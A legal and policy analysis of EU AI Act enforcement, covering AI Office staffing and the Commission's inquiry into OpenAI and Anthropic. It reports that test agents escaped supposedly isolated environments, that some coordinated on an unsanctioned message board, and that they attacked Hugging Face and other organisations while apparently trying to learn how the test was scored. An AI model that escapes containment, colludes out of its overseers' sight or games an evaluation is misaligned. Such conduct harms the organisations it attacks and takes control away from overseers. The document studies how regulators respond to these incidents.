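The Commission did not name any recipients. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gives the same number for all the requests combined and says the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both can be right if most or all of the developers that received safety questions also received copyright ones. Mätzler supports this by writing that providers of models with systemic risk got "additional questions" on Article 55.

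Whether a provider received a letter was not a reliable sign of its conduct. Virkkunen said that some providers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, although their agents had caused that summer's best-known incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests about those incidents in the autumn.

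The Commission wrote to dozens of companies within a month of gaining its powers, which is fast for a regulator. But it used the mildest of those powers first, and it asked questions that many of the companies should have answered in their documentation a year earlier.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

About 40 people in the AI Office supervise the safety of every leading model on the EU market. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August that the office had more than 140 employees. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In July, Stan gave a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. The two figures probably describe the same unit at different times or with different ways of counting.

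The work can quickly use up that capacity. As a rough example, if two people needed a month to examine each of 30 replies, this would take 60 months of staff time, or six weeks for a unit of 40 people who did nothing else. Colleagues in other units can check the copyright answers, but the safety unit also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. A single evaluation with access to a model's weights could occupy a team for months.

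The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit. In November, Pour Demain joined other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as their computing power use and test results.

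The letter's strongest point is about verification. A small team can read what companies send, but a well-written report may be misleading, and the team can find that out only by repeating some of the tests. The AI Office could check a sample of results this way instead of testing every model in full. If companies did not know which results it would check, they would have a reason to get all of them right.

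Besides the Scientific Panel and its independent evaluators, the Commission can draw on a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who supports its work on testing models. It has also put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender, with one part devoted to evaluating agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

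This help makes evaluations feasible, but it cannot replace permanent staff, because someone in the AI Office has to decide what to test, judge whether the contractor tested it properly and defend the conclusion against a company's lawyers. The AI Omnibus added a requirement for adequate resources to Article 64, but the requirement does not specify a number of posts, so it does little more than give the Commission an argument in budget negotiations.

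### Dependence on American companies

Most of the leading models on the EU market come from American companies, and European businesses have built products on them. This weakens the threat of a ban, because a ban would stop those products from working and the Commission would have to explain why to the businesses. A developer could also delay releasing its best models in Europe, or withhold them entirely, and blame the AI Act.

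But these companies also depend on European customers. The maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide revenue equals about eleven days' revenue, which a developer in a close race might accept in order to release a model early. If the EU accounts for a fifth of its revenue, two months without European sales would cost it slightly more than the fine, and some customers would not return. Restricting a model is therefore a more serious threat than a fine, if companies believe the Commission would do it.

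At a briefing on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

American trade pressure could still influence how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened trade measures. After it fined the social network X €120 million that December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The EU is also seeking American support for a global agreement on AI. According to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes Trump's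 losses in the November 2026 midterm elections will make an agreement more likely. A large fine on an American developer could complicate those talks.

Those cases show that the Commission fines American companies even when it is under pressure, but slowly. It fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, 13 months after opening proceedings. The X case took almost two years. If the Commission opened its first proceedings against a model provider in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would impose a fine between February 2028 and early 2029. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the Commission will have to rely on requests, evaluations and binding commitments to influence a model while people are still using it.

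## The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped AI agents

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission has since sent both companies formal requests for information and may open proceedings against them within weeks. But the AI Act exempts most testing before release, so the Commission may have to show that the Act applies to these tests. Whether it applies will also affect models that companies use only internally.

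### What happened

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

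Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Commission Vice-President Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The article adds that agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites.

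### From voluntary documents to formal requests

When its enforcement powers began in August, the European Commission announced that the rules for general-purpose models also addressed the risk of "AI acting outside human control". In its first requests, the Commission asked, among other security questions, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

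OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the break-outs. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent each company a formal request. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the requests public on 14 October.

Five days earlier, Virkkunen had met the Scientific Panel to discuss the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, the experts warned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and feared that many incidents went unreported. Virkkunen nevertheless considered the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported the same day.

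In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but named no company. The Commission confirmed the inquiry more clearly on 25 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Panel contributed questions to the requests after its October meeting. The AI Office asked both companies about all instances of models breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices.

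The question about all breaches may be the most important, because the public knows mainly about incidents that the companies chose to disclose. If a company leaves out a breach it knows about, the Commission can fine it for the incomplete answer, whatever a court decides about the testing.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although several news reports called its inquiry an investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies.

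On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. That should make it harder to portray the European inquiry as hostility to American business.

### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that a company develops for sale doesn't qualify, even if the company's engineers run experiments on it.

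The exemption can also be too narrow for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their papers' models or code on platforms such as Hugging Face may be liable under the Act. A doctoral student could therefore have legal duties for uploading a model to Hugging Face, even though a company might have none if its unreleased model breaks into the platform.

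The companies have a much better defence in Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escape puts an agent into service.

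He is right about the last point, because a provider puts a system into service only by supplying it for its intended purpose, and an escape does not do that.

A Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

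That theory has little support in the text. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place a model on the EU market, and it does not mention accidental effects on that market. The closest provision covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. The accompanying recital refers to output *intended* for use there, and that wording does not easily cover a break-in.

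The comparison with a virus also points to a gap in the Act. EU law on genetically modified micro-organisms sets rules for containing them in the laboratory and requires users to report accidents. The AI Act's testing exemption has no such containment rules.

The Commission could also argue that agents that left the simulation for the open internet were being tested in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check compliance. A provider that meant to keep its agents in a closed environment was not running such a trial. The argument would be more plausible if the provider knowingly gave them live internet access, but the rules on real-world testing concern AI systems and would not automatically trigger the duties for models.

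### Was the model already on the market?

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the provider places the model on the market. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before then. Whether that is correct depends partly on what counts as the same model.

Developers usually do one very large training run, called pre-training, and then produce several versions through further training. In its July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose model providers, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one such run as the same model. Under this definition, an unreleased version can belong to a model that customers already use.

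| What the company was testing | Is the test exempt? | Do the Article 55 safety duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | No | Yes |
| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Probably not, if a court accepts the guidelines | Probably |
| A new model that the company later releases in the EU | Probably, until release | Yes, from release |
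| A new model that the company uses only for experiments | Probably | Probably not |

The guidelines do not bind courts, and a company could object that later training can change a model's behaviour enough to make it a different model. That is a reasonable technical point, particularly for agents, but a company that relied on it would have trouble treating its next release as an update. It might have to write new documentation, a training data summary and a risk assessment for every version.

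Like a chatbot, the agent is also legally separate from the model inside it. If a company is testing an unreleased agent built on a model it has sold for months, Article 2(8) could exempt work on the agent without ending the company's duties as the model's provider.

Even if the test was exempt, the company could not ignore its results. According to the recital on research and development, companies must still comply with the Act once a product of exempt research reaches the market. If a company released a new model in September after an earlier version had escaped in July, its risk assessment for the new model would have to account for the escape.

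The Commission could therefore bring a narrower case about what the company concluded from the escape and which safeguards it added before release. A case like this would avoid most of the dispute over testing, and the answer to the October question about changes to risk assessment and security would provide much of the evidence.

### Do the safety duties apply during development?

Article 55 supports a broader reading because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks arising from a model's "development", as well as from its release and its use. The recital on incident reporting also refers to serious incidents caused by a model's development. Another states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

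The duty to notify the Commission about such a model can also arise before training ends. If nothing in the Act applied to unreleased models, much of this duty would be pointless.

Bloomberg's sources seem to have had this reading in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Their argument is better than the one the anonymous official gave Euronews in October, because it relies on a duty in Article 55 rather than on where the damage occurred.

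But the text supporting the opposite reading is at least as clear. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The recital that says systemic-risk models should always be covered also says that providers' obligations apply once the models are on the market, and in any case a recital cannot override Article 3.

The word "development" in Article 55 also makes sense on the narrower reading, because companies continue to develop models after release, and a risk that arises during training can remain when customers use the product. The early notification duty is harder to reconcile with that reading, but it may exist only to give the Commission time to prepare.

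The companies therefore have the better argument about a new model with no version on the market. A court would hesitate to uphold a large fine based on the single word "development" in Article 55 when Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing. The Commission's argument is better for a version of a model already on sale, because the exemption has ended and Article 55 expressly covers development. The strength of the Commission's case depends on facts that perhaps only the companies know, such as which pre-training run produced the escaped agents' models.

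### Did the companies have to report the break-outs?

If Article 55 applied, the providers had to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

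A break-in does not automatically meet this definition. If the agents only copied test materials from a company's server, it would be hard to identify any of the four harms. If they obtained Europeans' personal data, the incident could breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Serious damage to a victim's systems might count as harm to property. The public accounts of the break-outs do not settle these points.

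The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, is stricter because it requires them to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five days. A successful attack on another organisation probably counts as a serious breach, particularly if it involves hundreds of agents. Neither company has to tell the public when it informed the AI Office, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

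Under the Code, signatories should also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it awkward to argue that nobody expected them to manage risks during testing.

Still, signing a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a regulation. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not merely for breaking a promise in the Code. If Article 2(8) exempts the tests, it exempts them for signatories too. If the tests are not exempt, the Commission can use the Code as a detailed description of what the companies had accepted as adequate.

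A further difficulty is that the July break-in happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. EU law generally does not allow penalties that were not in force at the time of the conduct. The AI Office had also promised some leniency during the first year of the safety duties to signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code.

The Commission could still fine a company for a failure that continued after 2 August. For example, the company might have kept using a containment system it knew to be inadequate, or never reported an incident it had a duty to report. The Commission could also order improvements without fining the company.

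### Does it matter whether the agents hit European organisations?

Bot Mutiny's summary says that Hugging Face has global operations and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. This matters politically and would help the Commission show how serious the incident was, but it matters less for whether the Act applies.

If a model on sale in Europe escapes during a test in California and attacks only a company in Texas, the provider must still assess whether the same weakness could create a systemic risk in the EU. An attack outside Europe can be good evidence that it could. If Article 2(8) exempts a test, the exemption still applies even when the model attacks a company in Paris.

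Victims in the EU could matter more for reporting, because an attack that affects people there is more likely to breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights. They could also make an infringement more serious and increase the fine. The Commission therefore has good reason to ask about effects in the EU, even if the answer does not decide whether it has jurisdiction.

Victims may have other remedies. According to Bot Mutiny, a non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. In Europe, data protection and hacking laws also apply to tests that the AI Act exempts. But the EU's rules on hacking offences require intent, and a company that tried to contain its agents can say it never intended an attack.

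### What the case could mean for internal models

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, such as to write software or help train the next model. If models do more of this work, their first serious risks may arise before any customer can use them. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists incidents and the automation of AI research among the subjects member states discussed in November.

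The Act's obligations for models can apply even when a company uses its own model only internally. One recital says they should not apply if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat internal use as placing the model on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU.

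If a company keeps its best model private but relies on it every day to maintain the chatbot it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that this use is essential to the chatbot. The argument is much weaker if the model only tests ideas for future products. A model that generates training data for the next release falls somewhere between the two, and the Act does not say how important its contribution must be to count as essential.

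The rule about people's rights could help the Commission if an escaped agent accessed personal data in Europe. It is probably the best textual basis for the official's view that effects in the EU matter. But the rule seems to concern how a company uses its model, and an accident during a test does not clearly count as use.

If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office will have little power over a new model until the company releases it or uses it in one of these ways. Before then, the company could develop the model, run thousands of agents on it and deal with escapes privately. It would still have duties for its older models, but fulfilling them would not necessarily give the AI Office much information about the new one.

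That would also give developers a reason to keep calling a model experimental. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might reduce their obligations in ways that border on evasion, including by staying outside the Act's scope. A long period of internal use could reduce a company's obligations even if the company had a good commercial reason for it.

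If the Commission's broader reading prevails, the AI Office could ask how a company contains unreleased models, require it to report serious break-outs and intervene before release. This would fit much better with how leading developers now work. It would also raise the question of when supervision begins, since requiring a report before every minor experiment would be excessive.

Stricter oversight could discourage useful tests. Developers have to test whether a model can hack or escape before they can judge whether it is safe to release. If every failure in these tests led to a fine, a company might test less thoroughly or record less of what went wrong. The AI Office could reduce this risk by being lenient with companies that report failures promptly and reserving fines for poor containment, concealment or repeated failures. EU aviation law already protects staff who report safety problems,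 with exceptions for serious misconduct.

The inquiry may end without a ruling on these questions. If OpenAI and Anthropic instead make binding commitments on containment and incident reporting, other developers can still argue that the Act does not cover their internal tests.
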